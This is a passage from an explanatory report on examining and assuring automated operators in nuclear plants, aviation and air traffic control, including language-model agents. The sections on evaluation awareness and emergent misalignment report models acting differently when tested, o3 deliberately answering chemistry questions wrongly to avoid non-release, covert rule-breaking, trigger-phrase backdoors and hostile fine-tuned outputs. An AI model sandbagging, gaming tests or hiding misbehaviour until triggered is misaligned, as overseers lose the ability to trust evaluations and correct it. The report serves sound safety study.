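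Part 53 divides plants into two classes. In a self-reliant-mitigation facility, the plant can deal with accidents without its operators. Every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility, where the NRC still licenses each operator individually. To put a plant in the first class, the NRC has to find that its design meets five criteria, which are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*:

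1. The plant meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident.
2. The risk assessment comes out acceptable without human action.
3. The function allocation shows that no function required for safety depends on an action credited to a person.
4. The plant's response relies only on safety features that credible human errors cannot disable and that don't need manual operation when equipment fails.
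5. No human action is important to defence in depth, the practice of having several separate protections.

The fourth test is the most demanding, because it covers harmful actions by operators as well as their failures to act. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically, and the operators then cut them back. A plant where that could happen would not qualify, however well its automatic systems worked. At the plant with the leaking pipe, an automatic valve would pass only if the operator could not credibly hold it open or switch it off by mistake.

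At qualifying plants, generally licensed reactor operators replace individually licensed ones. A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, without individual applications. The Code's sections *Training, examination, and proficiency program* and *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* describe the two systems.

| | Individually licensed operators | Generally licensed operators |
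|---|---|---|
| Training | systems approach, in a programme the NRC approves | the same |
| First exam | the NRC approves each exam in advance and reviews the graded results | the plant examines under an approved programme, and the NRC may attend |
| Retest | at least every 24 months | at an interval set in the approved programme |
| Failed retest | off licensed duties until the operator retrains and passes | the same |

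The plant also reports the names of its generally licensed operators to the NRC each year. The licence stops applying to anyone who leaves a job that may involve the controls. Fitness-for-duty rules still apply.

These operators' training is reduced less than their paperwork. Although the safety analysis does not rely on their actions, they must be able to evaluate emergency conditions, start a shutdown and notify the authorities. This is sensible because a safety analysis covers only the events its authors considered.

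Part 53 reserves the lighter licence for plants that are supposed to reach safety by themselves. Bainbridge's last irony, that successful automation needs more training, seems to count against the lighter licence, but it concerns systems that a person has to take over when the automation fails. Much depends on whether the NRC applies the criteria strictly, because a developer who wants cheaper staffing has a reason to find that no human action matters.

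The NRC has continued to revise Part 53. In July 2026 it proposed a wide rewrite of its reactor rules, and its chairman said the commission might review the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The changes Power describes mostly concern construction, siting and plant design. In October the NRC finalised a change that lets developers reuse data from federal demonstration reactors in their applications.

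Aircraft makers have a commercial reason to make the same trade. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, which airlines would have had to pay for. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. The MCAS software helped keep the training short. Boeing reduced what pilots had to learn but still relied on them to cope if the software went wrong, a combination that Part 53 rules out for reactors.

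### Three people who had never flown

With enough automation, people might need hardly any training to operate an aircraft. Martos and Duerksen (2026) tested this in an FAA-funded simulator study, reported in *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle*. Participants used a ground station to control a simulated electric aircraft that took off vertically and flew forward on a wing.

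Three licensed pilots, with 315 to 7,600 hours of experience, used controls modelled on those of the F-35B fighter and displays like those in many current light aircraft. Three people who had flown only as airline passengers used a more automated system called EZ-Fly, which could follow a flight plan to landing and handle failures itself. Everyone had ground instruction and as much practice as they wanted.

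- **Loading.** Given a pencil, paper and a simple calculator, none of the pilots could work out whether the aircraft was in balance, although each had learned how for a licence. They said that they now use apps. The non-pilots saw the imbalance on a display and told the simulator's operator how to move the load.
- **Approach.** All three non-pilots noticed another aircraft on the runway in time. One pilot noticed it only when passing over it. The automated approaches were also more precise.
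- **Battery cooling failure.** All three pilots failed to reach the landing site. The automation brought all three non-pilots back.
- **Battery pack failure.** All six landed safely.

Martos and Duerksen concluded that the non-pilots flew more safely and precisely than the pilots, but EZ-Fly did most of the flying. In the battery failures the non-pilots had nothing to do, and the researchers had checked before the study that nothing the operator did would affect how the system performed. The pilots had never flown a vertical take-off aircraft, even in a simulator, and the warning display misled them. The temperature message stayed yellow until it was too late to land at the site, and two of the three pilots had worked for years at airlines, where amber means that a problem does not need immediate action.

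The study is also very small. If the two systems had been equally good in the cooling failure, a split of three successes on one and three failures on the other, in the observed direction, would still occur one time in twenty. By the arithmetic used for crew trials, three successes out of three show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above about 37%. Martos and Duerksen never put pilots on EZ-Fly or non-pilots on the other system, so they can't separate the effect of the automation from that of the people. They had also worked on EZ-Fly before, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

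Pilot licences now depend on how an aircraft produces lift, so aeroplanes and helicopters need different ones. Martos and Duerksen propose a new kind of licence based on the level of automation, with knowledge and skill requirements specific to each level. Adding a qualification to a full conventional licence would defeat the purpose of automation that is meant to reduce what a pilot must learn. In return, the aircraft would have to meet reliability requirements for every task it took over from the pilot. They argue that the FAA must change the rules for pilots, aircraft and operations together, because changing one alone would not work.

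They would also keep one function for a person at every level of automation. Someone in the aircraft or watching through a camera would have to look at the landing area and approve the landing from about 50 feet up, because databases and sensors may miss a hazard on the ground.

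## Can an AI agent be selected and examined like a human candidate?

Regulators examine reactor operators and pilots before letting them work. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls most of the UK's en route air traffic, has tried the same with software. In January 2025, instructors from the UK's air traffic control college watched two of the project's computer programs direct simulated aircraft through exercises that normally test trainee controllers, and both programs failed.

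Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe the exam, which they call Machine Basic Training, in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. They argue that automated air traffic control still looks distant after fifty years of research partly because academics simplify the controller's job to suit their methods. Software that does well on the simplified job may be far from able to do the real one, and an exam for trainee controllers offers a way to find out.

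### An exam for trainees, adapted for software

New NATS controllers begin with a five-month course. They study subjects such as weather and aircraft performance in the classroom and direct traffic in about 30 simulator exercises. In the simulator, a "pseudo-pilot" plays the aircraft crews over a voice link, and the aircraft fly through Medway, an invented and deliberately challenging block of airspace. Instructors grade each trainee on safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication, and human factors, which covers attitude to training and resilience after a mistake.

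UK regulations set out what the course must teach, and a NATS index matches each requirement to lessons and tests. Carvell and colleagues took the 39 objectives, such as spotting separation problems, that instructors test in practical exercises. They left out subjects that trainees are tested on in written and oral exams, such as aviation law. They then held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to decide which behaviour a program would have to show.

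Carvell and colleagues left communication and human factors out of the grading. The programs send typed commands through an interface, so nobody tests whether they speak clearly or notice when a pilot repeats an instruction wrongly. The simulator updates the flight records that a trainee would keep by hand, and the exercises fix the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. Examiners can also switch off the wind for a program that cannot handle it. These are large allowances, and the researchers call translating human factors a critical part of their future work.

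Developers can practise on the 30 training exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises stay hidden from them, as they do from trainees. Each program takes three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches, grades each competency on a four-step scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report with the evidence. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in all of them to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, so the assessor can forgive an isolated slip but fail a candidate whose reports repeatedly show the same flaw in technique.

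### Would another instructor have given the same grade?

To find out how much the grades depend on the grader, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by programs, and had at least seven instructors grade each one independently. Spearman's correlation shows how similarly two graders rank the runs, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. It averaged 0.59 across pairs of instructors. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures agreement across the whole panel, was 0.64. The two figures are almost the same finding, because for m graders

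average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

which gives 0.58 for seven instructors.

When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, the agreement disappeared, so the instructors were applying a shared standard. But a reliability of 0.59 leaves a lot of room for disagreement, and only one instructor watches each exam run. Averaging two instructors' grades should raise the reliability to about 0.74, according to a standard formula from test theory. More usefully, the instructors were as consistent about programs as about trainees. Their grades would probably have varied more if the programs' behavior had baffled them. This agreement does not show that the grades predict how safely a program would control real traffic.

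The exam also depends on the simulator, and Project Bluebird used its own instead of the college's. The researchers ran it with the instructions that real trainees had given and compared the resulting flight paths with the college's records. In each of the three exam exercises, fewer than 8% of aircraft strayed from their recorded paths by more than half the minimum separation, and the researchers checked those aircraft by hand.

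### The results

One of the two candidates, Hawk, follows a decision tree whose rules the developers wrote after interviewing controllers and instructors. The other, Falcon, plans a route and heights for every aircraft, then improves the plans by trying random variations and building on the best ones. Neither is a general-purpose AI agent. They can only direct aircraft, and an engineer can read every one of Hawk's rules.

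The table shows which competencies the assessor found satisfactory.

| Program and exam round | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | no | no | no | yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | no | no | no | no |
| Hawk, August 2025 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan. It did worse than Hawk on controlling, since its highly optimised paths looked less like the techniques the college teaches. It is debatable whether software should lose marks for this. An unfamiliar path may be safe, but the next controller has to take over the aircraft, and a human colleague can check a familiar manoeuvre much faster.

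In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, Richard Cannon of NATS gave another reason for the failures. The developers had limited how far ahead one of the programs could plan so that it could keep up with an exam in real time, and its planning and teamwork suffered. Cannon blamed processing power, not the program's method. An examiner would not accept slow thinking as an excuse from a trainee, because controllers have to keep up with moving aircraft. The excuse is more reasonable for a program, because a developer can fix the problem with better code or a faster computer.

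Hawk's developers used the assessor's comments much as a trainee would. In January, the assessor noted three cases where aircraft missed their agreed exit heights, and plans that did not seem fully developed. The developers changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance, and in August every aircraft left at its agreed height. But if both rounds used the same three exercises, some of the improvement may be specific to them, because the developers had read detailed reports on what went wrong in each.

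### Unsafe without a near miss

Neither program let two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The assessor still failed both on safety, citing one unsafe instruction from Hawk and six occasions when it had not ensured separation.

The college teaches controllers to leave traffic in a state where everyone would stay safe even if the controller said nothing more. Suppose an aircraft needs to climb through the height of another that is crossing its path, and the radar suggests they will pass six miles apart, one more than required. A program that looks only at the predicted distance would approve the climb. An instructor would mark this as an error, because a change in the wind or a slow response from a pilot could use up the spare mile. The trainee should stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have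 passed.

An expert instructor can learn more from three runs, 90 minutes in total, by looking at the candidate's method than by counting losses of separation. Three runs without a loss are very little evidence of how often one would happen, by the same arithmetic that applies to crew trials, whereas a candidate who keeps relying on forecasts will eventually meet a wrong one. Inferring future performance from method works for Hawk, which applies the same rules every time, and fairly well for people, who have habits. It is weaker for an AI agent that may use a sound method in one run and a poor one in the next.

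Project Bluebird has since built the instructors' idea of safety into a newer program, Mallard. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as another rule-based system. Before giving an instruction, Mallard is meant to simulate the results under different winds, with pilots who respond slowly, and with 15 minutes of lost radio contact in which every aircraft continues on its last instruction. It has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and its developers plan to test it in the exam framework. No later exam round has been announced, and NATS's March update, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), covers two engineering awards for the project. NATS now also uses the simulator technology to help select new trainee controllers.

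### Language models in the tower and the cockpit

The published Bluebird exams include no language model, but other researchers have given language models parts of similar jobs. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller for a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay, replying to the pilot's recorded transmissions. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded the replies from 1 to 5. The nine averaged about 4.1 for handling aircraft callsigns and for brevity, but 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score but got only 2.86 for correctness.

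A human expert regraded 180 of the replies and scored them about a point higher, but also gave correctness the lowest scores. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, so the agreement is weaker evidence. The exam was also partly unfair, because the models had no radar picture and did not know about other nearby traffic, so they would have had to guess some of the correct instructions. Even so, the gap between manner and content should worry an examiner, because a language model can learn from text to sound like an experienced controller, whereas a trainee who sounds like one has usually spent a long time learning the job.

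A trainee watches the traffic and speaks at the same time, and each task takes attention away from the other. Hawk and Falcon could see the traffic but did not have to speak, while the language models had to speak without seeing the traffic.

In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a full practical exam. They gave 12 language models control of the switches in simulated cockpits of a single-engine Cessna and a twin-engine Piper, while an imaginary captain flew. Each model faced each of 73 emergencies three times, without a handbook or checklist. To succeed, a model had to complete everything the aircraft's handbook requires without breaking any of its safety rules. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding in 72.6% of runs, but it succeeded all three times on only 53.4% of the emergencies.

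If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 72.6% chance on every emergency, it would succeed three times in a row on about 38% of them. The actual figure was higher, so it was dependable on some emergencies and poor on others. The examiner has to work out which ones without testing them all.

### Why a short exam says a lot about a person

Examiners of people face the same problem, but two facts about people help them. First, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as psychologists have repeatedly found since Charles Spearman's work in 1904. A candidate's answers to 75 questions are therefore some evidence of how they would answer questions the examiner did not ask. Second, people misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out most of them.

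Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put this second premise into mathematics. Let f* be the correct way of applying a concept, and let F be the set of all the ways, right and wrong, in which people apply it. A set of questions S is enough to test a person if, for any f in F,

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

If a candidate's way of applying the concept is in F, answering every question in S correctly shows that the candidate does not misunderstand it. The mathematical result does not apply to candidates whose way of applying the concept is outside F.

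In an invented example, the operator of the leaking pipe has to close the valve upstream of the leak. Suppose people go wrong only by closing the downstream valve or whichever valve is nearest. One question about a leak whose nearest valve is downstream would then be enough, since both mistakes would lead to the wrong answer. A language model might answer this question correctly and still choose the wrong valve whenever the alarm text lists the valves in an unusual order. No instructor would think to test for that, because no trainee makes that mistake.

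Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but they often could not use the concepts they had defined correctly. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance, their failure rate on those concepts was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for producing them. In one case, GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified the word as not rhyming. The researchers named the effect after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built.

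The models in that study are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would surely do better on rhymes. But the cockpit tests, which include GPT-5.6 Sol, show the same unevenness in a practical skill.

| Emergency | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engine fire in flight, Cessna | 2 | 100% |
| Engine fire in flight, Piper | 4 | 8% |
| Engine failure in flight, Piper | 12 | 97% |
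| Engine failure just after take-off, Cessna | 2 | 33% |
| Electrical fire in flight, Cessna | 10 | 47% |

All 12 models did worse on engine fires in the Piper than in the Cessna, though some of these rows are based on very few tasks. An examiner who saw a human pilot handle an engine fire perfectly in the Cessna, and engine failures almost perfectly in the Piper, would expect at least a decent attempt at an engine fire in the Piper.

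Yuan and colleagues found a partial explanation by reading the reasoning of four other models. Three of them closed a cooling vent on the burning Piper engine to starve the fire of air, although the handbook says to open it. A person who had never read the handbook might well make the same mistake. The most common kind of failure, inconsistency, was stranger. It occurred in 54.4% of the failed runs that the researchers analysed, and mostly consisted of a model leaving out, without giving a reason, a step that it had carried out in another run of a similar emergency. When a trainee carries out a step correctly, the examiner assumes that the trainee knows the step and will normally do it again, but the second assumption is unsafe for these models.

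People also make the wrong inference without a formal exam. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, collected about 19,000 judgments across 79 tasks. Participants saw whether a respondent had answered one question correctly, then said how this changed their view of whether the same respondent would get another question right. Their judgments followed predictable patterns, but the language models' successes often did not fit them. Where mistakes were costly, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because good answers had led people to trust the models too widely. In Greenwood's model of delegation, too, a machine that is better on average can be worse to delegate to, but in this study the cause is ordinary human intuition about ability.

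A language model that passes a medical exam may still not help the people who use it. Models have been passing medical licensing exams since 2023. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and had to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the description directly, the three models tested named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they liked, such as a search engine. Some participants left out important details, and some ignored correct suggestions.

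The losses in this trial happened in the conversation, and communication is one of the two competencies that Machine Basic Training leaves out. However, newer models may ask better questions, and an operator reading an alarm panel is more like a trained professional than a worried patient.

### A candidate that recognises the exam

Hawk gives the same instructions whether or not an examiner is watching, because its rules don't refer to exams. A language model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for the human comparison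 group.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found in September 2025 that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. In further experiments, this awareness reduced covert actions and its absence increased them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from o3 recognising the test, though exactly how much is unknown.

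Later models have made the problem harder. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one of its automated behaviour tests. When Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, the model commented on being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. OpenAI attached a similar warning to its results for GPT-6 Astra. These results reflect only what a model writes, so they would miss any cases where it recognised a test without mentioning it.

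An airline captain also behaves differently when a check pilot is on board, and anonymous audits of ordinary flights show how much. Psychologists distinguish between people's maximum performance, when they know somebody is judging them, and their typical performance. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli found that supermarket cashiers' speed on a short test they knew about was only weakly related to their everyday speed at the till. Aviation handles this problem reasonably well by using check rides to see what captains can do and audits to see what they usually do.

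That answer depends on every captain knowing that the check ride is a test, so that an examiner can discount all good behaviour by roughly the same amount. With a language model, the examiner can't choose a sensible discount without knowing in which runs the model suspected a test. Unlike a captain, a model may also try to do badly. In one of the tests by OpenAI and Apollo, o3 read that a high score in chemistry would prevent its release and deliberately answered some questions wrongly.

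Evaluation awareness is much less of a problem for exams of skill that the model is trying to pass than for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent will stay within its permissions or report its own mistake. Suspecting that a runway is simulated doesn't help a model land an aircraft. If GPT-5.6 Sol got the Piper's engine fire wrong while trying its best, the result is still valid. Plants assess reactor operators' conduct through background checks and supervision as well as exams.

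Examiners can also remove clues that a model is being tested. A language model controlling traffic over Medway could easily work out that it was in a test, because Medway exists only in training. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Bluebird simulator can instead replay recorded or live traffic over London and let a program control some of the sectors. This would leave the model fewer clues, though it might still recognise the test if the simulated pilots never made small talk.

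### Choosing among copies

Selection works for people because applicants differ, so a plant gains something by hiring the best scorers even when the test predicts performance only moderately well. Copies of one model have the same abilities, so examining a second copy shows more about how much the model varies from run to run, but it can't reveal a better candidate.

The lack of variety also changes the risk. Suppose, in another invented example, that one applicant in ten misunderstands overlapping alarms in a way the exam doesn't catch. A plant that hires ten people can expect one of them to have the misunderstanding, and colleagues may notice. If the ten learned independently, the chance that they all have it is one in ten billion. Now suppose the plant instead installs ten copies of a model, and one model in ten has the misunderstanding. There is a one in ten chance that all the copies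 have it, and otherwise none do. The average number of mistaken operators is still one, but if all the copies are mistaken, there is no colleague to notice.

A buyer can choose between different models, and between different set-ups of the same model, but average scores are a poor guide. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Max had similar success rates (59.4% and 58.9%). Gemini broke a safety rule in only about 0.5% of runs and mostly failed by leaving the job unfinished, while Qwen broke one in nearly 10%. A captain with a checklist could finish the jobs Gemini left incomplete, but might be unable to reverse the effects of Qwen's safety violations. Gemini would therefore be the better copilot for that captain, even though Qwen more often succeeded on all three attempts.

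A developer can also inflate an agent's exam score by testing many versions and reporting only the best result. Suppose a company makes 20 versions of an agent, each of which would succeed in 70% of all possible scenarios, and gives every version the same 30-scenario exam. By luck alone, the best version will score about 85%. If the company releases that version and quotes its score, the buyer will expect too much. A human candidate can't take the exam in 20 versions and keep the best result. The company can correct for this by testing the chosen version again on scenarios that played no part in choosing it. Project Bluebird plans to offer automatically generated scenarios, which would make this easier.

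The other parts of human selection are harder to apply to an AI agent. Employers ask about an applicant's previous jobs, but a newly released model has none, and an older version's record is weak evidence of how the new one will perform. Checking the applicant's identity becomes checking that the model the plant is using is the one that took the exam, which is difficult if a developer hosts the model and can change it without telling the plant.

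### What only software can sit through

Software makes up for some of this because it can take far more exams than a trainee could in a whole career. The Bluebird simulator can run up to 200 times faster than real time, so a 30-minute exercise can take as little as nine seconds. At that speed, the 299 faultless exercises needed to show a 99% success rate take about 45 minutes, and the 2,995 needed for 99.9% take seven and a half hours.

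The agent will often be slower than the simulator. The slowest model that Ghazanfari and colleagues tested typically took 1.74 seconds to reply, which is almost six minutes of traffic at 200 times normal speed. A developer can pause the simulator until the agent replies, and can run many copies side by side, but the test then doesn't show whether the agent is quick enough. Examiners have to check that separately in real time, where one of the Bluebird programs had trouble.

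Examiners can also test an agent on the same fault many times, because a model with no memory of earlier runs encounters it as new each time, whereas a person can be surprised by it only once. An examiner can give the agent the same leak a hundred times while changing one detail, such as the wording of the alarm or the order in which it lists the valves. This is the most direct response to the Potemkin problem. Examiners can't assume that a model will make the same kinds of mistakes as a person, but they can search for unusual ones by running far more tests than a person could sit through. The search will still cover only the details that the examiners thought to change.

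Marking is harder to scale up. Watching 2,995 half-hour runs would take instructors about 1,500 hours. Pepper and colleagues provide automatic measures of safety and efficiency but insist that trained controllers judge the programs too, because automatic methods miss judgments that depend on the situation. A language model could do some of the marking. In Ghazanfari's study, GPT-5.5's overall grades correlated at 0.67 with the human expert's, though the expert had seen the model's grades first. The model marked poor replies more harshly than the expert did, which is the safer error if it is choosing runs for people to review.

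Examiners could perhaps automate a check of the standard that Hawk and Falcon failed. The simulator could stop the agent at many points in each run, let every aircraft continue on its last instruction, and record whether any two came too close. Mallard already makes a similar check on its own plans. This test would probably have caught some of the failures that the instructors noticed, whereas a count of actual losses of separation would have given Hawk a perfect score.

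A large number of runs can't make up for a narrow set of scenarios. The Bluebird simulator varies speeds and climb rates in line with past flights, so it can produce many variations of ordinary traffic. Pepper and colleagues leave rare events, such as radio failures and aircraft entering airspace without permission, to future work. A human trainee's short exam also covers few rare events, but the examiner has some reason to expect that a person who understands ordinary traffic will cope with them. An agent could complete all 2,995 runs without meeting an aircraft whose radio has failed, so even a perfect record would be little guide to how it would handle one.

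## Can training and procedures assure an AI agent?

When a trainee controller fails an exam, instructors teach the missing skill and test it again. They don't expect extra lessons on keeping aircraft apart to make the trainee lie to colleagues. Training normally adds a skill to a character that has already formed and that the employer has already looked into. Owners can also correct an AI agent by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers found in 2025 that fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to those examples.

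### When a narrow lesson spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and gets an answer with an undisclosed security hole, then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave answers hostile or harmful to people about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions, fixed before the test, the rate was about 6%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the answers, which told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and called for humans to be wiped out.

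*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the user asked for the same insecure code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment then disappeared. So the code alone did not cause the change, and it seems to have mattered that the answers harmed a user who didn't know the code was insecure. A person whose job was to slip security holes into customers' software might also become less honest in other ways. But that would probably take months, and colleagues might notice, whereas GPT-4o changed after one short round of training.

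Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on wrong advice in many fields, by rewarding them for cheating on tests, and by using examples that each looked harmless on its own. They disagree about the cause. Some think the model already contains something like a misaligned character, which fine-tuning strengthens. Others attribute the effect to the intent the examples imply or to the training process. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation rests on different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other.

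The strongest evidence for the first explanation comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. It identifies a pattern in the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text) that is present before any fine-tuning. When the researchers removed this pattern throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. When they added it to a model that had not been fine-tuned, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that they could predict how aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. If this is right, the effect of training depends partly on a character that the model already has and that its developer has not fully examined.

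Repairing a model after its behaviour has changed is harder than preventing the change. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised a Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%. Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty as it answered raised its score on an honesty test above the original model's, but more than 20% of its answers were still misaligned. According to Domingues and colleagues, some remedies only hide the problem, leaving models that pass the standard tests but misbehave when a particular context triggers them.

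Measurement is also unreliable. Most studies ask from fewer than ten to about fifty questions and use another language model to judge the answers. The rate can change substantially with a different judge or pass mark, so the percentages above can't be compared with each other. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and applied it to eight models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways. Earlier work had found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice gave directly harmful recommendations. A plant owner could not tell from an overall rate which of these problems to guard against.

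For twelve of the thirteen datasets, they also trained a second version on the same prompts with good answers, and these versions showed almost no misalignment. So an owner who fine-tunes an agent on good examples should mostly be safe, but it is hard to know that the examples are good. Suppose the owner of the plant with the leaking pipe trains an agent on ten years of operators' logs. Some entries may be wrong, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as Bainbridge observed, and nobody will have marked the errors. Careless entries may do less damage than answers that harm a user. But in the persona study, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased the broad misalignment, so scattered bad entries may still do harm.

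### One correction for every copy

Fine-tuning also has advantages over training people. Retraining six crews means taking each off shift in turn, and some people will remember the lesson better than others. The warning from the Davis-Besse reactor never reached the crews at Three Mile Island, but if both plants had used copies of one agent, both could have received a corrected version on the same day.

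The owner can also test the corrected version before it does any work. Suppose the old version closes the wrong valve in 40 of 1,000 simulated leaks and the new one in 12. The owner can compare the two versions leak by leak. If the new version handles 35 of the leaks that the old one got wrong but fails in seven that the old one handled, an engineer can study those seven failures and decide whether they are worse than the 35 it fixed. If they are, the owner can go back to the old version. The owner can't compare a human operator before and after a training course this exactly, or undo the course.

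Because of emergent misalignment, this test has to include questions far from the subject of the training. If a new version gives misaligned answers to 6% of these questions, asking 50 of them has about a 95% chance of drawing out at least one such answer. But if it misbehaves only when some trigger appears, even 50,000 questions without the trigger would find nothing. Betley and colleagues built a model that gave misaligned answers only when a certain phrase was present, by putting insecure code only in the training examples that contained the phrase.

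A bad correction spreads as fast as a good one. Owners can limit the damage by trying a new version at one plant first, but this also delays good corrections.

### Following a written procedure

Owners can avoid retraining an agent by giving it written instructions. Procedures make people's behaviour more predictable and let colleagues check it. Researchers have tested how well agents follow procedures, mostly in customer service, where rules about refunds and cancellations are easy to write down.

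The best-known test is tau-bench, from 2024. An agent gets a policy document and access to a shop's or airline's database, then deals with a customer played by a language model. The test compares the final state of the database with the correct one. It also measures pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds on the same task k times in a row. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would have only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. When tau-bench appeared, GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

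Two later tests have nearly identical names. *SOP-Bench* (2025) tests agents on long industrial procedures, and the two set-ups it tested had average success rates of 27% and 48%. When agents had many more tools than they needed, they almost always picked a wrong one. *SOPBench* (2025) checks each action against written constraints, and several strong models of early 2025 passed only 30% to 50% of its tasks.

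Newer models do much better on some of these tests. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, requires an agent to either refuse a request that breaks the policy or carry out a permitted one correctly. The benchmark's telephone-support tasks also require the agent to guide the customer through steps that only the customer can take. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 solved 98.7% of these tasks. A plant could reasonably expect a current agent to follow a clear procedure most of the time.

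But an agent can reach the right result without following the procedure. *CXBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes a return without getting the customer's explicit confirmation. The database ends up correct, so the agent passes a test that checks only the database. *CXBench* therefore scores the process separately from the outcome. In the leaking-pipe procedure, the operator compares flow readings before closing a valve. An agent that skipped the comparison and relied on the alarm would still close the right valve whenever the alarm was right, so hundreds of simulated leaks with accurate alarms would not reveal the omission.

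Checking the route automatically is difficult. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several automatic methods of judging whether agents in tau2-bench had followed the policy. Their agreement with human judgments ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, where 1 is perfect. Calling every run compliant would have scored 0.688. Giving the best language-model judge the policy document lowered its score to 0.460. The human judges often disagreed too, until the researchers told them to consider only outcomes. The proposed solution is to turn each clause of the policy into a condition that software can check against the record of the run. This should be easier in a control room than in a shop, because a log can show whether the agent opened the flow readings before it sent the command.

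### Authority to leave the procedure

Good procedures for people also rely on people knowing when to stop following them. Section 91.3 of the US aviation rules lets a pilot in command break the rules as far as an emergency requires. It also makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. The pilot must send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report of the deviation if the agency asks for one.

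Reactor rules similarly let a plant depart from its licence in an emergency if it must act at once to protect the public and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first.

Smaller departures from procedure matter too. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 over New York. The crew's checklist for this failure was written for a plane at cruising altitude, with much more time, and they completed only part of it. The captain started the auxiliary power unit well before the checklist called for it, and US accident investigators concluded that this improved the outcome by keeping the electrical power on. Everyone survived the landing on the Hudson River.

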